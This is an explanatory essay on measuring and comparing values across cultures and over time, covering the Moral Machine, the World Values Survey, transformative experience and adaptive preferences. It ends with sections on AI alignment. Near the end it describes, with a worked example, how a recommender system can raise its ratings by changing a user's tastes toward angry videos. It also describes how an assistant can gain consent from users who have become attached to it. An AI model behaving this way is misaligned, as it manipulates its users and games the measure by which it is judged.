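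The dispute matters for comparing cultures because a forced choice may measure only how people break ties. Suppose 80% of people in each of two countries want cars to ignore age. When forced to choose, people in one country nearly always save the child, while people in the other split evenly. The Moral Machine would record a large cultural difference, even though most people in both countries want the same policy. Bigman and Gray can't show whether this happens, because they didn't survey anyone in the Eastern or Southern cluster.

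Even if people want an autonomous car to treat potential victims equally, an engineer still has to give it a rule, such as choosing at random, alternating, or staying on course. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, think people want impartiality, meaning that the victims' personal characteristics play no part in the decision. Participants mostly preferred impartiality, and they found staying on course the most attractive rule. Researchers who had offered only random choice as the equal option would have missed this.

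### Unrealistic crashes

Awad and colleagues accept that the outcomes in their crash scenarios are unrealistically certain, and say they needed this to keep the project manageable. Some of the results hold in more lifelike settings. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people steered through a virtual-reality simulation and again tended to save humans over animals, groups over individuals and the young over the old.

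But these were still life-and-death choices. Cecchini and colleagues tested ordinary traffic scenes, with ethicists in one study and members of the public in another. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether there was a collision. Character had the most consistent effect on people's judgements, and the Moral Machine has nothing comparable. They also found that text and video sometimes produced different results. A country's scores on fatal dilemmas may therefore be a poor guide to how its people will judge far more common events, such as a car cutting in at a junction.

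The way a question is worded can also make studies appear to conflict. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, compared English and Chinese participants. Both groups were more willing to sacrifice one person for five by flipping a switch than by pushing someone off a bridge. Both were also less likely to make the sacrifice than to think that others would find it acceptable. Earlier research had found the reverse on this second point, and Jiang and Harvey attribute the difference to how researchers had asked about acceptability.

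### Measurement invariance

The same questions can measure different things in different groups. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. In an invented example where this fails, researchers in two countries measure how much people value privacy by asking them to rate three statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree).

| Statement | Country A | Country B |
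|---|---|---|
| "I want to decide who enters my home" | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "My messages are nobody else's business" | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| "Nobody should check on me at home" | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 |

People in the two countries could value privacy equally and still produce these averages, because the question may not mean the same thing in both languages. For example, "check on" might suggest a kind neighbour in country B and an inspector in country A. The averages alone therefore don't show that people in country B care less about privacy.

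Statisticians usually write the expected answer to an item as

*x* = *τ* + *λη*

where *η* is how much the person has of the value, *λ* is how strongly the item responds to it, and *τ* is the item's starting level. In the example, *η* is 4 in both countries and *λ* is always 1. Every *τ* is 0 except for the third item in country B, where it is −1.5.

Researchers test in stages for invariance, which means that a survey measures a value the same way in each country. They first check whether the same items belong together in each country. They then check whether each item has the same loading (*λ*), which is how much the answer changes with the strength of the value, and then whether it has the same intercept (*τ*), which is the expected answer when the value's score is zero. If the loadings match but the intercepts don't, researchers can still compare countries on how the value relates to other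 things, such as age. To compare the countries' averages, they need both to match.

The test works here because the third item is out of line with the other two. If the word for "agree" were a little stronger in one language, all three items would shift together and the test would not detect the difference. Questionnaires about feelings have the same difficulty. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, a study of Chinese participants, warns that emotion words may not mean the same thing across cultures or after translation.

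### The dispute over the World Values Survey

Political scientists disagree about how far the World Values Survey's broad scales can be compared across countries. In 2016, José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested these scales, including the one from "survival" to "self-expression" values, and found that the items in them weren't related to one another in the same way in every country. They concluded that the scales are comparable only across a small number of rich democracies.

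Christian Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who had developed the scales, replied that this was the wrong test. They regard a national score as a summary of several attitudes that need not go together within every country, just as a cost-of-living index is useful even if rents and food prices move separately. They judge national scores by whether they are related to the things expected in theory, such as democratic institutions, and the scores do show these relationships.

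Bart Meuleman and colleagues later objected that such correlations can't show that the scores are comparable, because errors can correlate with a country's features too. In the privacy example, suppose that "check on" sounds kind mainly in poorer countries, where families rely more on neighbours. The faulty averages would then rise with national income, and the correlation would look like confirmation. Awad and colleagues' defence of the Moral Machine is similar to Welzel and Inglehart's argument, since it points to correlations with culture and wealth, so the objection applies to it too.

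Which side is right may depend on what the scores are for. If a company only wants to predict sales, a score that has predicted them well in many countries is useful even if nobody is sure what it measures. A government that wants to justify a policy by its citizens' values needs to know what they meant by their answers.

### Have national values moved together?

Many twentieth-century theorists expected countries to adopt similar, broadly Western values as they modernised. If so, today's differences between countries would shrink and so matter less for a forecast. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) tested this with World Values Survey data from 406,185 people in 76 countries, collected between 1981 and 2022.

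They used the 40 value questions that appeared in all seven waves of the survey and rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. For each question and wave, they calculated every country's average and then the standard deviation of those averages, a measure of how spread out they are. If three countries average 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the standard deviation is 0.1. If they later average 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, it is 0.2, and the countries have diverged even though the overall average is still 0.5.

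Countries diverged on 27 of the 40 questions. The spread in their answers grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of teaching children obedience. In each country's first survey, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis called obedience an important quality in children. In the latest surveys, 18% and 49% did.

Across all 40 questions, a typical country's distance from the global median grew by only about 0.003 per wave, or less than 0.02 over the whole period. This growth has also slowed. Among 33 countries with data for each decade, values were more spread out in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but their spread did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s.

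Jackson and Medvedev checked whether their result arose only because the survey had added more unusual countries over time, and it held among countries that took part repeatedly. The dispute over scales also matters less here, because they looked at change on individual questions. If Pakistanis have always understood "obedience" differently from Australians, comparing the two countries' levels is doubtful, but each country's trend may still be sound. The trend becomes unreliable if the word's meaning shifts within a country, as the meaning of "privacy" might in Marta's town.

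### Separate paths or the same path at different speeds

Differences between countries can grow even if the countries will end up alike. This could happen, for example, if two countries followed the same path, with one a generation behind the other.

| Acceptance of a practice | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early country | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Late country | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
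| Gap | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

A researcher with data up to 2000 would report a divergence that one with data up to 2040 would describe as temporary. Welzel's research on "emancipative" values, described in *Cultures and Persons*, gives this reading some support. These values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, rose in almost all the nations sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. However, some of the early national scores are extrapolations, because Welzel filled gaps in the record by projecting later trends backwards.

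Other evidence better fits the view that cultures follow separate paths. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, Jackson and Medvedev found that averages in Asia and Africa were stable, and Pakistan moved in the opposite direction from Australia on obedience. Wealth also doesn't have the same effect everywhere. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong.

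Borrowing another country's trend would have improved a forecast for Hong Kong but worsened one for Pakistan. Adding Canada's rise of 0.25 to Hong Kong's starting point gives 0.54, which is 0.10 too high, while assuming no change would have given an error of 0.15. On the acceptability of divorce, Australia's score rose by 0.29 between its first and latest surveys. Adding that to Pakistan's first score of 0.10 gives 0.39, but the actual figure was 0.15, so assuming no change would have been off by only 0.05.

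A single global forecast is therefore likely to be wrong in many places even if it gets the world average right. The council wanting to borrow a survey should look for one from a nearby country with similar income and, ideally, a similar religious make-up. Similar income has been the best predictor of similar values throughout the period, and the effect of being neighbours has roughly doubled, from 0.16 to 0.35 on a standardised scale. This advice is only a rough guide for sensors, because answers diverged most on questions about private morality rather than monitoring at home.

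### Different changes within one society

Countries may also be the wrong unit of comparison. In *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, Nickel (2025) criticises the "Simple Change Model", in which a technology arrives and nearly everyone in a society replaces one set of values with another. The contraceptive pill's effect is usually described this way, with sexual freedom replacing chastity and fidelity.

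Nickel thinks many Americans did not go through that change. Black Americans had only recently, and tenuously, regained control over having children after slavery ended. They encountered the pill alongside forced sterilisation, as one of several technologies that helped to stigmatise Black fertility. Their values also changed, but they started and ended in different places. Nickel calls this *differential* value change, and gives evangelical Christians as another example.

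He also describes *emergent* value change, in which a group acquires values for a new activity without giving up any old ones. His example is a teenager in California in the 1990s who makes friends online and comes to care about open access to information. The teenager's parents don't understand computers, and he had no earlier view on the matter to replace. Nobody notices a conflict until people with these values meet people without them.

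When groups change their views in different ways, the average may not show it. Suppose approval of sensors in Marta's town starts at 50% among both homeowners and tenants. After a landlord uses the data to evict someone, approval rises to 70% among homeowners, who control their own devices, and falls to 30% among tenants. If the groups are equally large, the town's average is still 50%, and the council will report no change.

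The historical examples make Nickel's claim plausible, but he says his categories still need empirical testing. It is also unclear how common such splits are. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement had risen within some countries and fallen within others, with no general trend. The weak effect of personal characteristics in the Moral Machine doesn't count against Nickel's claim, because the players were judging self-driving cars, which almost none of them had lived with.

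People may hold a value in every setting or only in some. Many people accept automated monitoring at work that they would reject at home, and these attitudes conflict when they work from home. A survey of office workers might therefore fail to predict what the same people think of sensors in their kitchens, let alone what people in another country think.

### Comparing countries as a natural experiment

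Differences between countries can also be useful, because a technology rarely arrives everywhere at once. A natural experiment is a situation in which events, not researchers, divide people into groups that researchers can compare. Suppose sensors go on sale in Marta's country five years before they reach a neighbouring one, because of a delay in approving their radio frequency. Before the sale, 70% of people in her country and 68% in the neighbouring one think a daughter should visit daily. Five years later the figures are 50% and 62%. The estimated effect of the sensors is the difference between the two changes:

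(50 − 70) − (62 − 68) = −14 percentage points

The subtraction removes whatever affected both countries equally, along with any fixed difference in how people understand the question. But it gives the right answer only if the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A frequency delay is a good example because it has little to do with how people feel about their parents. Usually the timing is related to the attitudes being studied. Stockholm got a congestion charge and Edinburgh didn't partly because of what voters thought, so comparing later opinion in the two cities would mix the effect of the charge with the attitudes that led to it.

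Other events can also interfere, as when Hong Kong passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997, which may have affected its values more than rising incomes did. Countries also influence one another. People in the neighbouring country may read about the sensors and start to question daily visits before they can buy any, which would make the estimated effect too small. Countries that copy one another also don't count as independent cases, a difficulty known as Galton's problem, so ten neighbouring countries with the same attitude may be closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

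Data from the Moral Machine could be used to compare people's moral preferences before and after driverless cars arrive. In the accepted manuscript of their paper, Awad and colleagues say that preferences may well change once driverless cars have killed identifiable people, and that their data will be needed as a baseline. Driverless cars now operate in some American cities, so researchers could put the same dilemmas to people there and in similar cities without the cars. They would have to account for how companies chose the cities.

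### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

When two countries differ over a technology, their people may want different things or expect different effects from it. In the Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of artificial intelligence in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Americans may care more about jobs or privacy, or the two groups may care equally but Americans may expect more harm.

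Even equal levels of concern can have different causes. Suppose people judge sensors by multiplying the chance of a data leak by how bad they think it would be, from 0 to 10.

| | Chance of a leak | How bad | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 5 | 3.0 |
| Country B | 30% | 10 | 3.0 |
| Country C | 30% | 5 | 1.5 |

C shares A's values but not its expectations, and B's expectations but not its values. If engineers cut the real risk to 10% and everyone believes them, concern falls to 0.5 in A and C but only to 1.0 in B. A survey of the level of concern alone would have given no reason to expect A and B to diverge.

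The Moral Machine's finding about jaywalkers could reflect different values or different circumstances. Awad and colleagues suggest that players in poorer countries are more tolerant of jaywalking because they are used to seeing people break rules without much punishment. Such a player might agree with a German player that reckless people deserve less protection, but not see crossing on a red light as reckless. In that case, better enforcement would shrink the difference without changing anyone's values.

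Researchers can separate expectations from values by asking about each in turn. The council that borrowed the survey could ask a small sample of its residents how likely they think a leak is, and then how they would feel about the sensors if experts had shown the risk to be 10%. If their answers to the second question match those in Marta's town, most of the original difference probably came from different expectations. This works less well when people don't accept the premise, as many won't in a country where officials have often lied about risks.

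## Whether earlier or later values should count

Most residents of Marta's town told the council that they did not want sensors in their own family. Suppose the council knew that most of them would be glad to have the sensors after living with them for a few years. It would still have to decide whether to act on the answers residents gave or on the answers they would give later.

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in individuals facing a decision that will change them, such as having a child or emigrating. A council has the added difficulty of choosing for other people.

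### The argument for present values

The case for going by what people value now runs like this:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if it serves a desire she has now.
2. The residents now want old people to be free from monitoring at home, in future years as well as this one.
3. The approval they would feel later is not one of their present desires.
4. So they have a reason to refuse sensors, and their later approval gives them no reason to accept.

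The first premise is a form of Humeanism, a view named after the philosopher David Hume. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* defends this view against an objection by Thomas Nagel, who imagined someone with a passing desire today to eat a persimmon tomorrow. Nagel thought it would clearly be irrational to act on that desire. Pettigrew (2018) gives a similar case in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't enjoy it then.

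A Humean can answer that Erik also wants, now, to be comfortable in old age. But this answer weakens the third premise, because if the residents care now about being content later, they have a present reason to take their later approval into account. Derek Parfit pressed this kind of objection, and Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, accepts that Parfit was partly right and that future reasons sometimes have authority over present decisions.

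Parfit also described a case that favours earlier values. A young Russian socialist is due to inherit land and signs a document giving it to the peasants. Only his wife can cancel the document, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, because he expects wealth to corrupt his ideals. Years later he asks, and Parfit thinks she should refuse. Similarly, a resident who fears she will stop caring about privacy could ask the council to follow her present answer even if she later asks it not to.

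### The argument for later values

Supporters of a new technology often say that people will be glad of it once they have it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, works out what this argument has to assume. For the sensors, it would go as follows:

1. If the town gets sensors, the residents will later prefer having them.
2. Their preference will be reasonable and won't rest on misleading evidence.
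3. If people can reasonably expect to have such a preference later, and to be in no worse a position to judge, they should have it now.
4. So the residents should want sensors now.

The third premise is plausible because something like it seems to hold for beliefs, but Harman thinks it fails for desires. If you know that better evidence will convince you tomorrow that a bridge is unsafe, you should already doubt the bridge today. By contrast, if a 14-year-old girl has a baby, she will probably love the child and reasonably be glad she had it, yet she should still wait until she is older. Her later preference will depend on loving a particular child, and before she conceives there is no such child to love. Beliefs are all meant to be true, and the truth doesn't change with time, but what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom we love and who we have become.

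On Harman's explanation, the argument still works in ordinary cases. She once decided to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she knew she would be glad of it the next day. Her expected gladness was a good sign that working was the better choice. The girl's gladness is not a good sign that she chose better, because she would feel it even if waiting would have been much better.

People may also be glad of their choice whichever option they pick. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a bleak novel and a cheerful one. In a version with invented numbers, a reader who finishes the bleak one rates it 3 and the cheerful one 1. If she finishes the cheerful one, she rates it 9 and the bleak one 5. She is glad of her choice either way, but she rates the book she read 3 in one case and 9 in the other. Asking whether the residents will be glad of the sensors leaves out how good their lives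 would have been without them.

This is a problem for governments that judge policies by whether people think the policies make them better off. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this standard gives no definite answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy either way. In 2019, Paul and Sunstein raised a related problem about nudges, which steer people towards an option without forcing them. People may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Pettigrew has since looked for a way to judge nudges that avoids this problem.

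### The argument that the date does not settle it

The objections to both arguments suggest that neither set of values has authority simply because of when people hold it:

1. Sometimes later values deserve more trust, and sometimes earlier ones do.
2. In each case, something other than the date explains why.
3. If we reversed the order and kept everything else the same, we would still trust the same values.
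4. So a value has no authority just because it comes earlier or later.

Harman describes a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices while feeling happy about them. Before she takes it, we should trust her earlier values. If she had taken it years ago and it was about to wear off, we should trust her later values instead. In both cases we trust the values she holds without the drug, because the drug distorts her judgement.

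The third premise is the most doubtful. When a person holds a value can matter, because only the present self can act. Pettigrew denies that rationality requires people to give all their past, present and future selves equal weight, partly because doing so could alienate them from their own decisions. The date can also be useful evidence, since people usually know more about sensors after living with them. This is a reason to listen to experienced users, including those who have given the sensors up, but not to favour whichever opinion comes last.

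### Transformative experience and cochlear implants

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals and sends them to the hearing nerve. The philosopher L. A. Paul uses it as an example in the third chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014). A man born deaf can't know what hearing will be like for him until he hears, and hearing may also change what he cares about. Paul calls gaining that knowledge an epistemic change and coming to care about different things a personal change. An experience that brings about both is transformative. Tasting durian, a strong-smelling fruit, for the first time is only epistemically transformative, according to the *Transformative Experience* entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

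*Transformative Experience*, a review of the debate (Villiger 2024), goes through Paul's argument step by step. To choose rationally, the man has to estimate how good each outcome would be, multiply that by its probability, and add up the results for each option. How good hearing would be for him depends partly on what it would be like. Paul thinks he has to find this out by imagining it, and he can't imagine a kind of experience he has never had. His calculation is therefore missing a number, and the facts he does have can't make up for it, because the unknown part could be good or bad enough to outweigh them. If hearing would change his preferences, he must also decide whether to use his present or later ones.

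Waiting to see what he thinks afterwards may not produce a clear verdict either. *'Transforming' self and world* (Finlay and Molano-Fisher, 2008) describes how Patricia Molano-Fisher, its second author, got an implant after 50 years of profound deafness. She lost the comfortable world she had known and was overwhelmed by noise. Her relationships changed, and the implant turned out to be a mixed blessing.

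The choice is more controversial when parents make it for a baby. *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005) recounts how Deaf people protested against implants in the 1980s and early 1990s, especially in young children. The protesters saw themselves as members of a minority culture, not as disabled people in need of a cure. Some deaf adults argue that it is reasonable for them to be glad nobody cured them, so parents should leave other deaf babies as they are. Harman accepts that their gladness is reasonable but rejects the conclusion, because they value lives and characters that deafness has shaped, and it hasn't yet shaped the baby's. The same objection would apply to an adult who argued for implants only because he was glad to have had one. Harman also believes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, which she admits is controversial, but her objection doesn't depend on that belief.

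Opposition to implants can soften without any change in how people feel about their own deafness. In a text published by Gallaudet University, a deaf writer who grew up with deaf parents says they would choose to stay deaf. The writer used to strongly oppose implants, but says their views about giving implants to young deaf children have gradually changed.

### Can other people's experience guide the choice?

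One reply to Paul is that the man could ask people who already have implants. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, imagines a mysterious box. Everyone who has opened it reports an amazing new experience, is glad to have opened it, and seems to lead a more fulfilling life afterwards. It would be rational to open the box without any idea what the experience is like.

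According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul answers that a choice about one's own life should be authentic, meaning that people must work out its value for themselves. This has some force for the man considering an implant. It matters less for the council, which isn't choosing its own way of life and mainly needs to know how sensors would affect the residents.

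Testimony has other problems that matter to the council. Harman points out that parents may say their lives are better because of their children when they mean that they are glad their children exist. She thinks further questions can often show which they mean. Sarah Moss, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, raises the problem of whom to ask. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't assume that she has a 50% chance of finding birth miraculous. Similarly, someone born deaf can't safely rely on the testimony of people who lost their hearing as adults, and residents who don't want sensors can't safely rely on that of enthusiastic early buyers.

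Another reply is that higher-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, can guide the choice. Pettigrew's example is Giang, who values seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more. He thinks spending time with his friend Gail would make him do so, which gives him a reason to spend time with her. Similarly, the deaf man might want to become someone who loves music, or want to avoid becoming someone who feels less at home among his deaf friends.

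Paul's own solution is similar. She suggests that people ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like, good or bad. Villiger reports several objections. If the unknown quality of hearing could outweigh everything the man knows, it could also outweigh the value of discovery. And curiosity doesn't help him choose between two options that would both transform him.

Higher-order preferences are useful when they are clear, but Pettigrew thinks they shouldn't always override what people care about directly. Higher-order preferences can also change. After a year of being able to hear, the man might be pleased to have become someone he had once hoped never to be, and he would again have to decide whether his earlier or later preference counts.

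### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's proposal is to treat a person as a group of selves, past, present and future, on whose behalf the present self makes decisions. The present self uses her own beliefs about what is likely to happen but takes a weighted average of all the selves' values. When the outcome of each option is certain, the formula is

*U*(*x*) = Σ *α*<sub>i</sub> *U*<sub>i</sub>(*x*), adding over every self *i*

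Here *U*<sub>i</sub>(*x*) is how good option *x* is by the values she has at time *i* if she chooses *x*, and *α*<sub>i</sub> is the weight given to her self at that time. The weights add up to 1.

Pettigrew applies this to Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She doesn't much like the conformity of police work, but she knows that people tend to adopt values that fit their jobs.

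| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If her future self has weight *w*, police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w* = 2 + 16*w* and conservation scores 6, so she should join the police if *w* is more than 1/4.

Aneri still needs a way to choose *w*. Weighting all her selves equally, which might seem fair, makes *w* depend on how she counts them. If she counts one past, one present and one future self, *w* is 1/3. If she is 20, has 30 years of work ahead of her and counts one self for each year, she has 20 past selves, one present self and 30 future ones. Then *w* is 30/51, or about 0.59, and her present self has a weight of only about 0.02.

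Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who are closely connected to the present one, for example because they share its memories, beliefs or values. Past selves may also deserve some weight if they made sacrifices that benefit the present self. But he finds few strict rules for setting the weights, and these are closer to moral rules than to rational ones. Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short statement of his view, says that such moral duties leave "a lot of wiggle room".

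Giving less weight to selves with very different values avoids the absurd result that a future self who cared intensely enough would always win. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's examples, wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires, he will want to leave the money to his children. On Pettigrew's view, what the retired Fernando wants counts for less the further his values are from Fernando's present ones. The drawback is that the more a technology changes people's values, the less their later approval counts, even when the change is an improvement. Someone who would become much less prejudiced by living abroad would have to give less weight to his more tolerant self's opinion.

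The result also depends on the scale. Suppose the 18 in Aneri's table reflects only a habit of using bigger numbers, and her future satisfaction should be 9 on her present scale. She would then choose the police only if the weight on her future values were more than (6 − 2) / (9 − 2), or about 57%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Paul doubts whether people can make such comparisons reliably. Paul also objects that the method treats a person's future self like a stranger whose interests she has to balance against her own.

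Pettigrew acknowledges that the recommendation can also depend on how finely outcomes are divided, a problem he thinks he can solve. In his example, adopting a child scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When he divides the adoption outcome by whether the child turns out introverted or extroverted, adoption's score falls to 0, so the recommendation reverses although nothing about the choice has changed.

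Even so, the method can help people find where they disagree. Aneri only has to decide whether her future self deserves more than a quarter of the weight, not exactly how much. The council could similarly work out how much weight later approval would need for sensors to be the better choice, and then argue about whether that much is reasonable.

### When later approval is only adjustment

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for cases where people stop wanting what they can't have because this relieves their frustration, without noticing that they are doing it. His model is the fox in Aesop's fable that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He distinguishes adaptive preferences from learning through experience, and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

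One way to tell adaptation from learning is to see what happens when the old option comes back. Suppose Marta's job no longer allows her to visit her father daily, and after two years of sensors he says he doesn't miss the visits. If her hours change and he immediately wants them again, he had probably just adjusted to losing them. If he has tried both and still prefers the sensors, he has probably learned something about what suits him. But the test can miss adjustment that has lasted so long that people no longer want the old option when it returns.

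The philosopher Martha Nussbaum pays more attention to what people have settled for. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They seemed to feel no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to think about their situation. They then demanded clean water, electricity and a visiting health worker.

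Nussbaum accepts some adaptation. Children who want to fly like birds eventually give up the wish and are probably better off for it. To distinguish giving up this wish from accepting dirty water, she uses a list of ten central capabilities, which are things people should be able to do or be, such as living in good health and being safe from violence. If people approve of a situation in which they lack one of these capabilities, their approval is weak evidence that the situation is good.

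Critics worry that such a list lets outsiders overrule people about their own lives. Nussbaum replies that it protects opportunities, which people remain free not to use. Her reply works well for clean water but is less convincing for deafness, because outsiders could dismiss a deaf adult's satisfaction as mere adjustment when she may value different things, as a dialysis patient might.

Elster's and Nussbaum's ideas suggest some checks that the council could make if most residents came to approve of sensors:

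| What to check | Suggests a good change | Suggests adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Choices when daily visits are possible again | People who have tried both keep the sensors | Many people go straight back to visiting |
| The reasons people give | The sensors let them do things they value | Visits were never much use anyway |
| Old people's lives, apart from their opinions | They get help sooner and have as much company | They are lonelier but say they are content |

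None of these checks is conclusive. For example, people may keep the sensors because of status quo bias, which the reversal test is meant to detect.

The residents' present rejection of sensors could also be adaptive. They formed their views in a town where visiting was the only way to know that an old relative was safe, so they may have learned to value something they had no choice about. In Nussbaum's example, the women's earlier acceptance deserved suspicion and their later anger deserved trust. The council would therefore have to examine both sets of values in the same way.

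### What people would want if they knew everything

Another approach is to use a full-information account, on which what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want for her as she actually is. The philosopher Peter Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him, although he doesn't want any. If this approach works, the council doesn't have to choose between earlier and later values, because it can ask what a Marta who understood both lives would recommend.

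David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single viewpoint can take in all the lives a person might lead, and Connie Rosati made a similar case in 1995. In a passage that Villiger quotes, Sobel says that people can be vividly aware of the facts about a life and still be "dead to the import" that experience later reveals. So the informed Marta would need something like first-hand experience of each life.

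Living the lives one after another won't give her this, because each one changes how she experiences the next. Sobel's example is an Amish person who knows no other way of living. Someone who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience that life as he does. The informed Marta could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then have to compare lives she had led with conflicting values, and she might not judge sensibly after taking in so much at once.

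Rosati adds that how a life strikes someone depends on her character. The informed Marta must have some character, and any character would make her more receptive to some lives than to others. If she could appreciate them all equally, she would be so unlike the real Marta that it is hard to see why the real Marta should take her advice.

The objection matters less when people only need a particular fact. Lonnie can learn about dehydration without living a different life, and Marta can learn that the sensors have no cameras. The objection is much more serious when the technology changes the experience people are judging. Visiting a father when that is the only way to know whether he is safe is not quite the same as visiting him after checking an app, and someone who has got used to the app may no longer be able to appreciate the difference.

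### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, applied the idea of idealised values to the whole of humanity in a 2004 essay, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that an extremely powerful AI should try to achieve roughly what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. In his simplest example, someone chooses box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense, he wants box B.

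The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Yudkowsky used "spread" for cases where the result of the extrapolation is hard to predict, and he thought the AI should be cautious about acting in them.

One objection is that the result may depend on the order in which people go through the steps of reflection. Suppose Marta gives privacy a weight of 5 and safety a weight of 4. Reading about old people who lay on the floor for hours after a fall adds 3 to the weight she gives safety. Talking with like-minded friends adds 3 to whichever value has the higher weight at the time.

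| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Friends, then reading | Privacy 8, safety 4 | Privacy 8, safety 7 |
| Reading, then friends | Privacy 5, safety 7 | Privacy 5, safety 10 |

She goes through the same two experiences each time but ends up with opposite priorities. The numbers are invented, but the effect would arise whenever some kinds of reflection reinforce what a person already thinks. In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith argues more generally that a person can be idealised in many ways and that there is often no fact about which is the right one.

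A defender of Yudkowsky's proposal could say that the AI should act only where every reasonable order leads to the same conclusion. This seems sensible, and it would probably still rule out a device that secretly sold people's data. But it would give the AI no guidance on Marta's choice between privacy and safety. If the AI then left things as they were, it would in effect favour whatever people already had.

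### AI systems that change the preferences they serve

Companies often judge an AI system by whether its users are satisfied. If the system can also change what satisfies them, it may score well without serving the preferences they started with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, analyses this problem using a mathematical model in which a user's preferences can change over time and the system's actions can affect them. Developers usually model those preferences as fixed.

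This can go wrong. Suppose a reader rates long articles at 5 a week and short, angry videos at 2. After two weeks of videos, her tastes change and she rates the videos at 9.

| What the system shows for ten weeks | Total by her preferences at the time | Total by her original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Long articles | 50 | 50 |
| Angry videos | 2 × 2 + 8 × 9 = 76 | 20 |

A system that tries to maximise her ratings over ten weeks will choose the videos, even if nobody intended it to change her tastes. Carroll and colleagues found that limiting how far ahead a system plans can help somewhat. In the example, a system that considers only the current week starts with articles, because they score 5 and the videos score 2. But that system could still change her tastes by accident.

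Judging the system by her original preferences would avoid this problem, but it would also count against a system that helped someone come to enjoy difficult music. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment (agreement between a system's behaviour and what people want) for cases where preferences can change. Each either risked allowing undesirable influence or was too cautious. This is the same dispute as the one about sensors, except that a system in daily contact with its users has many more opportunities to change them.

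### Should an AI system's values stay fixed after training?

Many common methods record people's preferences at one time and train a model to follow them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. The review criticises current methods for treating those preferences as if they were the same for everyone and never changed. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) draws on 172 papers and reaches a compatible conclusion, defining alignment as an ongoing process between people and AI systems.

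Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a more ambitious argument that no fixed statement of values, whether a set of written principles or a score learned from people's choices, is enough to keep increasingly capable systems aligned. It has three premises:

1. Facts about what people choose can't by themselves establish what anyone ought to do.
2. Human values conflict, and there is often no common scale for weighing them.
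3. AI systems change the world in ways that change what value terms mean.

For the third premise, Spizzirri gives the example of an assistant trained to get users' consent before it acts. At first, consent just means the user says yes. If users later become attached to the assistant and agree to things they would otherwise have refused, people need to distinguish saying yes from agreeing freely, which the original instruction doesn't do. Spizzirri concludes that the trouble starts when developers stop revising the specification, and that systems need values that keep developing through interaction.

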